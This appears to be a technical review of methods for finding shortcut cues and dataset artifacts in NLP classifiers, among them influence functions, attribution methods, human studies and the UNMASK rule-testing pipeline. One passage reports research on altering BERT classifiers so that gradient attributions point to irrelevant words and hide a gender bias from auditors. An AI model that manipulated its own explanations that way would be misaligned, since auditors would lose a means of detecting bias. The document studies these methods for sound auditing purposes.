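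Basu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their ImageNet comparison. When they trained the network for two more passes through the complete data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, even though no image had been deleted. Noise that large can easily hide the effect of deleting a single image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Three of them arise because retraining and influence functions answer different questions:

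- Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula describes small changes around the finished model.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Most networks stop training early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The other two are real errors, from treating the change as linear and from approximating H⁻¹. In every network Bae and colleagues tested, the three differences in the question were larger than the two errors. They then defined the question that influence functions do answer: how would the model change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are now? The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three measures of an example's effect, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

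| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | The modified question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", but the results for LeNet are only moderately good, and the experiments deleted just 20 random examples per network. Neither study tested a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Bae and colleagues did test a two-layer language model, where early stopping was the largest source of mismatch.

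For finding artifacts, it may not matter much if influence estimates poorly match the effect of deleting single examples. More than 2,000 MultiNLI examples fit the overlap rule, so the model could still learn it after losing any one of them, and even a perfect estimate would give each a tiny influence. The effect of the whole group is what matters, but adding up separate estimates is risky because Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation gets much worse as more examples are removed. The retraining check by Han and colleagues is more relevant because they removed 1,000 examples at once from a text classifier's training data.

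Better approximations of H⁻¹ address only one of the five parts. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews several, including K-FAC, which replaces each layer's large matrix with two small ones that take little compute to invert. The paper still describes using influence functions in deep networks as an open challenge.

### A test with known training evidence

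Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions in a setting where the right answer was roughly known. They trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained each model a second time without the sentences that had a particular property. One such property was containing words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. Without those sentences, the largest model's accuracy on such words fell from 86% to 54% (guessing gives 50%). They then took the test sentences that only the model trained on all the sentences got right and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

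The success rate varied widely by property. With the best of three approximations, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right property when it was "there are" with a quantifier. The figure was at most 51% for words like "anymore", 30% for reflexives like "himself", and 35% for facts, such as which country a city is the capital of. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations. A word-matching search found the reflexives every time, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three properties.

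Many of the apparent misses were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". This is another reason not to treat a missing cue as proof that the model doesn't rely on it. Dividing by the length of the gradients helped to find overlap in MultiNLI, but with the same division, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the extra weight that the division gives to very short texts.

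These were small language models trained from scratch, with one random seed per setting, so the percentages may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers. The ranking method probably matters for classifiers too. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than an almost identical incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not work well enough for reflexives and words like "anymore". Building the sentence pair requires knowing which word to change, so only someone who already suspects a cue can use the more reliable ranking.

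## Which approach finds the same artifact most often?

Instance attribution finds a handful of influential training texts, but the reader has to work out what they have in common. Token attribution picks out words, but only from the text whose prediction is being explained. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two into training-feature attribution, which scores the words inside the influential training examples. The published version of their study, from 2022, also comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tests word statistics, token attribution, instance attribution and the combination on the same artifact.

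### Scoring the words of training examples

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) extended the idea to images and gave a general recipe. Let S be the score that an instance attribution method gives to a training example for one prediction. Token attribution, which normally explains the model's output, can explain S in the same way. With plain gradients, the score of a word in the training example comes from ∂S/∂x_j, where x_j is the word's embedding.

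The split is exact in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights. The prediction for a test text x* is

Σ_i Σ_k y_i × x_ik × (A x*)_k, with A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Here y_i is the label of training text i, x_ik is how often word k occurs in it, and X is the table of all these counts. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one word in one training text.

Suppose the only two training texts are "film", with label 0, and "film ten", with label 1. With λ = 1, the prediction for the test text "ten" is 0.4. Instance attribution gives the whole 0.4 to the second training text, and the formula splits this into 0.6 for "ten" and −0.2 for "film". The first training text gets no credit because its label is 0, although deleting it would lower the prediction to 0.33.

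Neural networks have no such exact split, so users have to choose a method for each step. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested several combinations, including RIF+G, which pairs relative influence (RIF) with gradients (G). Relative influence is a version of influence functions that corrects for the size of each example's gradient. Plain influence functions favour outliers, so *RelatIF* (2020) introduced relative influence to keep them out of the top ranks.

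Pezeshkpour and colleagues present the results in three forms:

1. A heatmap of an influential training example, with its high-scoring words highlighted.
2. Token counts. The program takes the top-scoring words from many influential examples and lists the ones that come up most often.
3. A discriminator. This is a logistic regression that learns to tell the most influential training examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain. The words with the largest weights go on the list.

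The discriminator needs only the ranking of training examples, so it also works with instance attribution alone.

Training examples can reveal a cue that is missing from the test input, but token attribution can't. Bacha and George fine-tuned an image classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training photos of sheep. The classifier relied on the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when it was missing. For one of these errors, a standard attribution method for images highlighted the sheep, while the combined method highlighted the red square in the most influential training photo.

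Something similar could happen with text. If nearly all favourable training reviews contained a rating, a classifier might count a missing rating against a film, and no word in the review would explain the error.

Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels matter, using small photos and a different classifier. They kept only the top fifth of a training photo's pixels, trained for one step on the result, and measured the loss on the test photo. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random fifth of the pixels raised it by 0.08. The advantage over random pixels shrank as they kept more of the photo, and it was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels.

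### Ratings in film reviews

The main comparison uses ratings such as "8/10" in IMDB reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose test reviews that contained a rating and measured Hits@5, the share of reviews in which a rating was among the five highest-ranked words.

| Approach | Hits@5 |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| PMI | 20% |
| Competency (the z-test of Gardner and colleagues) | 0% |
| Token attribution: gradients | 64% |
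| Token attribution: integrated gradients | 78% |
| Instance attribution alone | 0% |
| Training-feature attribution | 48–99% |

The figure for random words is about what you would expect from picking five tokens at random from a 300-token review. Instance attribution scored 0% because it ranks whole reviews. Even if every influential review contains a rating, the rating is a few tokens among hundreds, and the method does not show the reader where it is.

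The scores for the two word statistics, PMI and competency, aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods. Token attribution needs a trained model and produces a separate list for each review, while PMI and competency produce one list for the whole training set, so every test review gets the same five words. If any rating counted as a hit, their scores could only be 0% or 100%, so the 20% for PMI presumably means that one of its five words was a rating. A developer who read those five words would find the artifact, even though 20% is much lower than 78%.

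Competency probably missed the ratings because its z-score favours common words. Words like "bad" and "great" are much more frequent than any particular rating, and they correlate with the label because they express sentiment.

The best form of training-feature attribution clearly beat integrated gradients, but the worst was 30 points behind, so the choice of method for each step mattered more than whether the two steps were combined. A developer who doesn't know the artifact can't tell which combination will do best. Pezeshkpour and colleagues picked RIF+G and integrated gradients for their later experiments after seeing the results on ratings and word overlap.

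The token attribution scores might have been higher with better settings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the gradient over the dimensions of each embedding. When Bastings and colleagues planted cues in BERT, this averaging found far fewer of them than the L2 norm did, and the choice of baseline for integrated gradients mattered about as much. Poor settings could therefore explain part of the best combination's lead over token attribution, though better gradients might also improve the combinations that use them.

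BERT usually kept its prediction when Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted or replaced the rating, so in some reviews the rating may hardly have mattered, and a low attribution score for it would be correct. Training-feature attribution takes its words from the training reviews, where ratings can stand out because the model learned from them, regardless of how it used the rating in the review being explained. A hit rate of 99% is therefore good evidence that the method can find this artifact in the dataset, but weaker evidence that it explains single predictions better than integrated gradients.

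### Word overlap in HANS

The second comparison uses HANS pairs, where the cue is lexical overlap. Token scores for the test pair can't reveal this cue, because every word of a HANS hypothesis is also in its premise. Any hypothesis word a method highlights will therefore be a shared word, even if the method is no better than chance.

Training pairs don't have this problem, since most MultiNLI hypotheses contain some words that are not in the premise. If a method keeps highlighting the shared words but not the others, a reader can notice the pattern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore checked whether the top-scoring word in a training pair appeared in both sentences.

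| Approach | Top word occurs in both sentences |
|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% |
| Instance attribution alone | 32.0% |
| Training-feature attribution | 37.9–80.9% |

Instance attribution doesn't score words, so its 32.0% presumably reflects which pairs it selected. A word from a pair with more overlap is more likely to be shared, and so to count as a hit. If so, word scores added only 6 points in the weakest combination and 49 in the best.

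A good NLI model could also score high here, since comparing two sentences properly involves paying attention to the words they share. The case for a shortcut rests on the choice of test pairs, which were errors where the model had predicted entailment and overlap was the likely reason. The same heatmaps would be much harder to interpret on pairs that the model got right.

### Does similarity find causes or look-alikes?

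The combinations that did best on HANS ranked training examples by similarity, meaning how close their final vectors were to the test pair's. They may have done well by retrieving training pairs that look like the test pair. HANS pairs have complete overlap, so any method that finds similar pairs will find ones with a lot of overlap, whether or not the model relies on it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had warned in their earlier comparison of instance attribution methods that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all".

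Similarity is certainly good at finding look-alikes. In one experiment, they replaced a random token in each sentence of every MultiNLI training pair and used the altered pairs as test inputs. Euclidean distance between the final vectors ranked the original pair first every time. Relative influence did so in 92.5% of cases, and plain influence functions, with their preference for outliers, almost never did. (When a token was simply missing, the rates for distance and relative influence fell to 37% and 33%. That is odd, since a replacement also removes a token.)

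Two other results count against the suspicion. The researchers ranked training pairs with Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose model that turns sentences into vectors, without fine-tuning it for their task. The ten highest-ranked pairs had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.41, compared with 0.40 for random pairs and 0.57 for pairs found with the classifier's own vectors. So a general resemblance between texts isn't enough to explain the higher overlap, and fine-tuning must have brought pairs with a lot of overlap closer together. Sentence-BERT is an imperfect control, because its vectors represent meaning and may carry little information about whether two sentences share words.

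Relative influence also found pairs with almost as much overlap as Euclidean distance did. If that was still true in the later study, the advantage of the similarity-based combinations must have come from the second step, which scores words. By Bacha and George's definition, a word in a training pair scores highly if it affects how closely the pair's vector matches the test pair's. So the vectors probably encode overlap, but a classifier can encode a property without using it to choose a label. Researchers could test this by training a second model on data in which overlap doesn't predict the label. If the similarity-based method still highlighted shared words for that model, its hits on HANS would be poor evidence that the original classifier relies on overlap.

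*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum requirements for methods that explain a prediction with similar training examples. First, the ranking of examples must change when an untrained model replaces the trained one. Second, the top example must have the predicted label. Third, when researchers merge several classes into one, the top example must come from the same original class as the test input. For example, if the model labels a cat "animal", the top example should be another cat, not a frog.

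| Method | Depends on the trained model | Same label | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between raw inputs | No | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Euclidean distance between final vectors | Yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Relative influence | Yes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Plain influence functions | Yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Distance between final vectors passes the first test, so it reflects the model and not just the input. As Hanawa and colleagues explain, the other two tests measure whether people would find an explanation convincing, so they can mislead in a search for artifacts. If a classifier recognises animals by the grass behind them, a photo of a frog on grass may well be the best explanation for its prediction about a cat on grass, but the third test would count it as wrong.

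Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, give some idea of how often look-alikes are influential in generative language models. They trained one small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on old books, had each model write short texts, and ranked the training passages for each text. To test a ranking, they trained the model on the top passages for one more step and measured how much the probability of the text changed. On Wikipedia, BM25, a standard search method that matches words, did well. Its top passage changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for their method and 1.6% for a random passage. With the top ten passages, BM25 fell behind, at 57% compared with 78% for their method. On the books, where influence is more a matter of style, the figures for ten passages were 103%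 for BM25, 355% for their method and 50% for random passages.

So training passages that share words with the generated text can influence it, especially when a model repeats facts, but shared words are a poor guide to other kinds of influence. The test probably favours the researchers' own method, because that method trains the model on the generated text and measures the effect on the training passages, which is nearly the test's calculation in reverse. The researchers also retrained the book model without the top passages for a few generated texts, and their method again performed best.

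Their method can also score each token of a training passage, since the loss it measures is an average over tokens. But those scores wouldn't help much with finding a classifier's shortcuts. A high score for "not" would mean that training on the generated text had changed how well the model predicts that word, but it wouldn't show how the word affects a label.

### Tweets and yes-or-no questions

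Ratings and overlap were known artifacts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unknown ones, starting with a dataset of about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They trained on 5,000 of the tweets. They chose this dataset because Sap and colleagues had found in 2019 that classifiers for such data tend to rate posts in African-American English as more toxic.

The researchers read the influential training tweets and found nothing unusual. They then summed token scores over the misclassified tweets, ignoring words from a list of hate speech terms, and did the same with training-feature attribution. Each approach gave six tokens. To check them, the researchers replaced each token with the mask token in tweets that contained it and counted how often the prediction changed.

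| Token | Found by | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| white | Training-feature attribution | 33.3% |
| you | Both | 13.6% |
| the | Token attribution | 12.7% |
| is | Training-feature attribution | 12.5% |
| . | Token attribution | 12.1% |
| : | Token attribution | 11.1% |
| @ | Both | 10.5% |
| ! | Training-feature attribution | 7.6% |
| & | Token attribution | 7.1% |
| trash | Training-feature attribution | 5.0% |
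| A random token | – | 1.8% |

All ten tokens affected the predictions more than a random token did. The six found by token attribution changed 11.2% of predictions on average, and the six found by training-feature attribution changed 13.8%, or 9.8% without "white". Neither approach was clearly better by this measure. The word statistics PMI and competency also did reasonably well, ranking "is", "trash", "the" and the full stop highly.

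"White" may not be an artifact. "Trash" is in the same list, and masking "white" in "white trash" removes part of an insult, so a good classifier might change its prediction. The full stop and the colon are more convincing artifacts, because punctuation shouldn't make a tweet toxic. But the comparison with a random token could be unfair, since a tweet can contain several full stops, and masking all of them would disturb it more than masking one random token. None of the ten tokens is an obvious marker of African-American English, so the lists don't explain the bias that prompted the search.

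The other dataset was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Instance attribution was useful on its own here. The researchers noticed that the most influential training questions often had the same form as the test question. The top training example for "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?"

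They then used the discriminator for test questions that contained the word "same". For half of these questions, "same" was among the ten words most strongly associated with influential examples. This supports their earlier impression, but a person found the pattern by reading the examples and chose the word to look for.

Then they rephrased the questions. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of the predictions. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23%. The second result shows a serious weakness, but the form of the question may not be the cause, because a model that made little use of the question would also keep its answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that this form of question doesn't correlate with either answer in the data, so it doesn't quite fit their definition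 of an artifact.

### Can people find the cue?

A method's hit rate assumes that someone will recognise the cue once it is on the list. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. They planted three kinds of cues in IMDB training reviews:

- **Adjectives.** They picked six common, neutral adjectives and inserted one of them into each positive review that had a suitable place for it.
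- **First names.** They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six very common names.
- **Pronouns.** They left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the others to "they", "them" and "their".

The cues did not predict the label in the test reviews, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes. Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and a different kind of cue. For each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews with the method's explanations, and had to name the cue words and the label that went with them. Students could also type in their own texts to see what the model predicted.

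| Method | Cues identified | Correct label for the cue | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance attribution (RIF) | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution (RIF+G) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The result for instance attribution is the clearest. The average would be 3.7% if one student found two of the six words and the other eight found none. In that case, the 100% for correct labels would come from a single student. Most students gave up early on this task, understandably, since the explanations were long film reviews with nothing highlighted.

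The difference between integrated gradients and training-feature attribution is much less certain. Each percentage averages only nine sessions, and the pairing of methods with kinds of cue was random. If students found 70% of the adjectives but only 20% of the names and pronouns regardless of the method, a method paired with adjectives in five of its nine sessions would score 48%, and one paired with them in two would score 31%, which is almost exactly the difference in the table. If each student's pairing was independent, one method would get at least three more adjective sessions than another about one time in six. Giving every method the same number of sessions with each kind of cue would have removed this problem.

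The students also tried more texts and spent more time when they used training-feature attribution. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that influential training words take more checking. The extra checking may have contributed to the better result, since a student who tests 29 texts has more chances to find a cue than one who tests 22. Even with the best method, the students missed more than half of the planted cues.

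Word statistics would probably have done very well here, but the study left them out because its purpose was to debug particular errors, and word statistics describe the whole dataset. The planted adjectives would have been easy to spot in a list of these statistics. Suppose a training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and an adjective occurs in 50 of each. Planting it in a sixth of the positive reviews raises the positive count to about 217. Then 81% of the reviews containing the adjective are positive, and its z-score is about 10, twice the threshold that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI. A developer looking for artifacts of this kind should start by counting words.

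### What each approach needs and returns

For ratings and overlap, the best version of training-feature attribution had the highest hit rate, but only on test sets full of the cue. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe this dependence on a good validation set as the biggest caveat of their approach. Such a set is difficult to find for someone who doesn't yet know what the artifact is. Token attribution had the same advantage in the rating test. Its hit rate would have been lower on an ordinary sample of reviews, many of which have no rating, however good the attribution scores were.

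| Approach | Needs | Returns | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (PMI, z) | Labelled data | One list of words for the dataset | Whether a model relies on the words |
| Hypothesis-only baseline | Labelled data and a new model trained on the hypotheses | One accuracy for the dataset | Which words give the label away, or any cue that depends on the premise |
| Token attribution | A trained model and a text with the cue | A score for each word of that text | Overlap, or a cue that is missing from the text |
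| Instance attribution | A trained model, its training data and a text | A ranking of training examples | Which part of an example matters |
| Training-feature attribution | The same, and preferably many texts that the cue affects | Scores for words in training examples | Whether a highlighted word is an artifact or valid evidence |

Word counts can also miss shortcut cues, as Ravuru and Srivastava found in a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, which are mostly valid evidence of toxicity. None referred to any of the eight demographic groups marked in the data, although classifiers often associate mentions of such groups with toxicity. Patterns proposed by a language model covered six of the eight groups.

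The table has no column for success rates because the approaches have no common measure of success. A hypothesis-only baseline couldn't be used in the rating test because a review has no second text to leave out. It also can't detect the overlap cue in HANS.

Even for a cue that both approaches could find, a baseline's accuracy covers all the texts, while a hit rate covers only the texts that contain the cue. For example, an NLI dataset might have three equally common labels, with a word that always gives the label away in 10% of the hypotheses and no clues in the rest. The best hypothesis-only baseline would be right 40% of the time, because it would always be right for the hypotheses with the word and right a third of the time for the others. If only 1% of the hypotheses contained the word, the baseline's accuracy would drop to 34%, barely above chance. If the classifier being explained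 relies on the word wherever it appears, a perfect token attribution method would have a hit rate of 100% in both cases.

If a full NLI model trained on the same data ignores the word, a good attribution method should give the word a low score. The baseline's accuracy is still 40%, since it depends only on the data. Ravuru and Srivastava found a real case of this in MultiNLI. When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction were ten times as high as for other pairs, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the pattern.

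## How can a suspected cue be confirmed?

Words with high attribution scores are only suspected cues. The scores may not reflect what the predictions depend on, and even if they do, the words may be legitimate evidence for the label.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered BERT classifiers so that gradient-based scores moved to irrelevant words while predictions hardly changed. The altered models gave the same label as the originals for 99% of sentiment sentences and 98% of NLI pairs. But the share of texts in which the top-scoring word was a stop word, such as "the", rose from 14% to 97% for sentiment and from 5% to 79% for NLI. They also altered a classifier trained on the gender-skewed biographies of surgeons and physicians. Gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token before and 56% below it afterwards, so an auditor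 who trusted the scores would have missed the bias.

Integrated gradients changed little in the basic version of this test. LIME doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it, though other researchers have found ways to fool it. Developers have no reason to tamper with their own classifiers, so the risk is mainly to people who audit someone else's. But two models can agree on almost every text and have very different gradient rankings, so a ranking alone isn't enough to establish what the predictions depend on.

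Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the model should be using the word. The word "not", for example, is only sometimes necessary for the right label. Joshi and colleagues give an example where it isn't, with the premise "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This ..." The contradiction comes from "angrily", so removing "not" shouldn't change the prediction, and a high score for "not" would be a bad sign. A high score would be a good sign in "The differential will not grow", where "not" is necessary for the right label.

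### Masking and deleting

The quickest test is to hide the suspected word and run the model again, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did with suspicious tokens in tweets. This test can be unreliable because the altered text may be unlike anything the model has seen.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by masking it. Every masked input is then the same single mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the model's output for it depends on pretraining, the random seed and other settings instead of anything the model learned about sentiment. Longer texts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hase and colleagues accept that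 the masking caused the change in output, but they object that the size of the change partly reflects how this model happens to treat mask tokens, which people don't expect a measure of importance to reflect.

Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with half or more of the tokens removed, so that the model also trains on texts with gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also produces a new model, so it is of limited use for finding out what an existing model relies on.

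Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used Gemma, a generative language model with 2 billion parameters, to measure how unnatural altered texts are. They counted a text as out of distribution if Gemma predicted it less well than 99% of the original SST-2 sentences. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, at least 97% of texts with unknown-word tokens were out of distribution. With deletion, the figure was between 20% and 81%, depending on which attribution method was used to select the words. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, it was between 1% and 11%.

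For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, no removal method had more than 2.3% of its sentences flagged as unnatural. The definition should flag about 1% of untouched sentences, but it flagged only 0% to 0.5% of the masked ones. A measure that scores masked sentences as less surprising than real ones probably can't detect unnatural text in this model.

### Replacing and rewriting

Replacing a suspected cue can keep the text natural, and it can also show whether the cue overrides everything else. For example, a developer can change the rating in a film review to one that contradicts the review. Deleting the rating shows only whether the prediction depends on it. For the BERT model that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested, the most misleading rating flipped about four times as many predictions as deletion did, so a developer who only deletes suspected cues may seriously underestimate the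 model's reliance on them.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) provided the first evidence about ratings in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They trained a T5 language model to fill masked parts of a text so that a classifier would change its prediction, and searched for the smallest edit that worked. For one review that praised a war film's characters and acting, changing only the final rating from "7/10" to "4/10" switched the prediction from positive to negative, using a RoBERTa classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB.

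To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues took the 902 of 5,000 reviews whose predictions they could flip by changing at most 5% of the words. They listed the tokens that the edits removed or inserted most often relative to their frequency. When the target was a negative prediction, the top three removed tokens were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When the target was positive, the top one was "4/10". This sample over-represents reviews in which a few words decide the prediction, so it doesn't show how often ratings matter in general. The lists also contain "excellent", "horrible" and "awful", which ought to change a prediction. So even when an edit proves that the classifier depends on a word, a person still has to decide whether it should.

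Rewriting may also change the text in ways unrelated to the cue, and the new text may need a different label. A person or another model has to check the label, and either can be wrong.

### When the cue and the label disagree

Another way to test a model is to keep the cue and collect examples whose correct label contradicts it, as in HANS. If the model still predicts the label that usually goes with the cue, it is probably relying on the cue. But the model may be struggling with something else in those examples, such as the unfamiliar grammar in HANS. The gap that Joshi and colleagues found for BERT also appears for RoBERTa-large, which was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs with full overlap but no entailment and on 93.6% of the comparable pairs in MultiNLI. The shortcut therefore looks serious on HANS but almost absent on MultiNLI.

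For some cues, no such examples exist. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all of them in contradictions. He found such phrases by ranking two-word sequences with a modified version of LMI, the measure that Du and colleagues used for single words:

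LF-LMI = log(count of the phrase with the label) × log [ p(label | phrase) / p(label) ].

The logarithm weakens plain LMI's preference for common phrases, as these figures for contradiction show. The value for "in the" in the last column follows from the formula and the published counts.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | LMI | LF-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 3,269 | about 2.2 |
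| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 3,097 | 7.75 |
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1,962 | 8.26 |

A phrase that occurred only ten times, always in contradictions, would score about 2.5. The formula therefore scores rare phrases well below "nobody is" without the smoothing that PMI needs.

Román Jaimes then had a language model, gpt-5-mini, create the missing counterexamples. It kept each hypothesis and edited the premise slightly to change the correct label. For instance, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became false when the new premise put the boys' trampoline inside. Two models had to approve each new pair. The final test set had 468 original pairs and 468 edited ones, so each hypothesis appeared with two different labels.

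ELECTRA-Small, a compact BERT-like model trained on SNLI, labelled 81.6% of this set correctly, compared with 89.4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. It got both versions right in 63.5% of cases. Román Jaimes takes the gap between 81.6% and 63.5% as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons. But most of that gap would appear even if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, since a model with 81.6% accuracy would then get both right about 67% of the time. Separate accuracies for the original and edited pairs would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report them.

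The results are also harder to interpret because the judges treated anything the premise didn't mention as absent from the scene. Under this rule, a caption that mentions no people makes "Nobody is swimming" true. Román Jaimes argues that SNLI's photo captions already work this way, but a model that answers "neutral" for such a caption isn't necessarily using a shortcut. The test also pools all the phrases into one score, so it may show that the model struggles when wording and label conflict, but not which phrase, such as "nobody is" or "is sleeping", causes the errors.

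### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava test one cue at a time and combine several of these approaches. Their method, UNMASK (August 2026), works as follows on MultiNLI:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 pairs in batches, without labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each rule against its description and its results, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and broken rules cuts 625 candidates to 172.
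3. Fisher's exact test looks for associations between rules and labels in 70% of the pairs. It calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the rule and the label were unrelated. Rules that pass must pass again on the other 30%, and a score based on strength, frequency and precision selects ten of them.
4. For each rule, the program takes pairs that have the cue but a different correct label. It checks whether the trained classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often there than it does without the cue.
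5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs that have both the cue and its usual label, removing the pattern but keeping the label. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer.
6. The program measures how much the classifier's probability for that label changes. The classifier counts as relying on the cue if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level.

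The table gives the ten rules. The changes in probability are averages over three training runs, apparently of BERT.

| Rule | Usual label | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Change (points) | BERT relies | RoBERTa relies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the shorter text's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
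| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Words like "all" or "no" in both texts, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
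| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

### Correlation and reliance

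An odds ratio compares how common a cue is inside and outside one label. Ravuru and Srivastava introduce the problem with the word "never", which they say goes with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. That number alone can't show whether BERT uses the word. In their results, however, 2.86 belongs to a rule covering 21 negation words, of which "never" is only one, and both models rely on it. The published percentages fit a negation word in about 158 of 500 contradictions and 139 of 1,000 other pairs, since

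(158 / 342) / (139 / 861) ≈ 2.86.

The rule about "no" and "none" in the third row from the bottom is a better example of correlation without reliance. Its odds ratio is almost twice as high, and BERT relies on it, but editing the same 78 pairs had almost no consistent effect on RoBERTa (t = −0.11). The other two rules that only BERT uses are less clear examples, because RoBERTa's probabilities tended to fall, though not reliably.

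Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise the rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, because neither model passed the test for it. This is weak evidence, and whether BERT relies on the pattern is still an open question. Based on the published percentages, only about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs fit the rule, five of them contradictions. The edits lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the rules that BERT is counted as relying on. With the same average and spread, about 70 edited pairs would have been enough to pass, but there were only 27. All three training runs used the same 27 pairs, so their agreement doesn't make up for the small number.

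The fourth step deserves more attention than the paper gives it. All ten rules passed it for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Small samples may explain some of the unconfirmed rules. But at least for "no" and "none", checking examples where cue and label disagree would have led to the wrong conclusion about RoBERTa.

### What the edits can get wrong

An edited sentence can pass the code's check for a pattern and still contain the cue. In one original hypothesis, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" because no one knows the style. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The code accepts this sentence, which is still negated, because the list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT also reacts to "cannot", the 7.9-point drop understates its reliance on negation.

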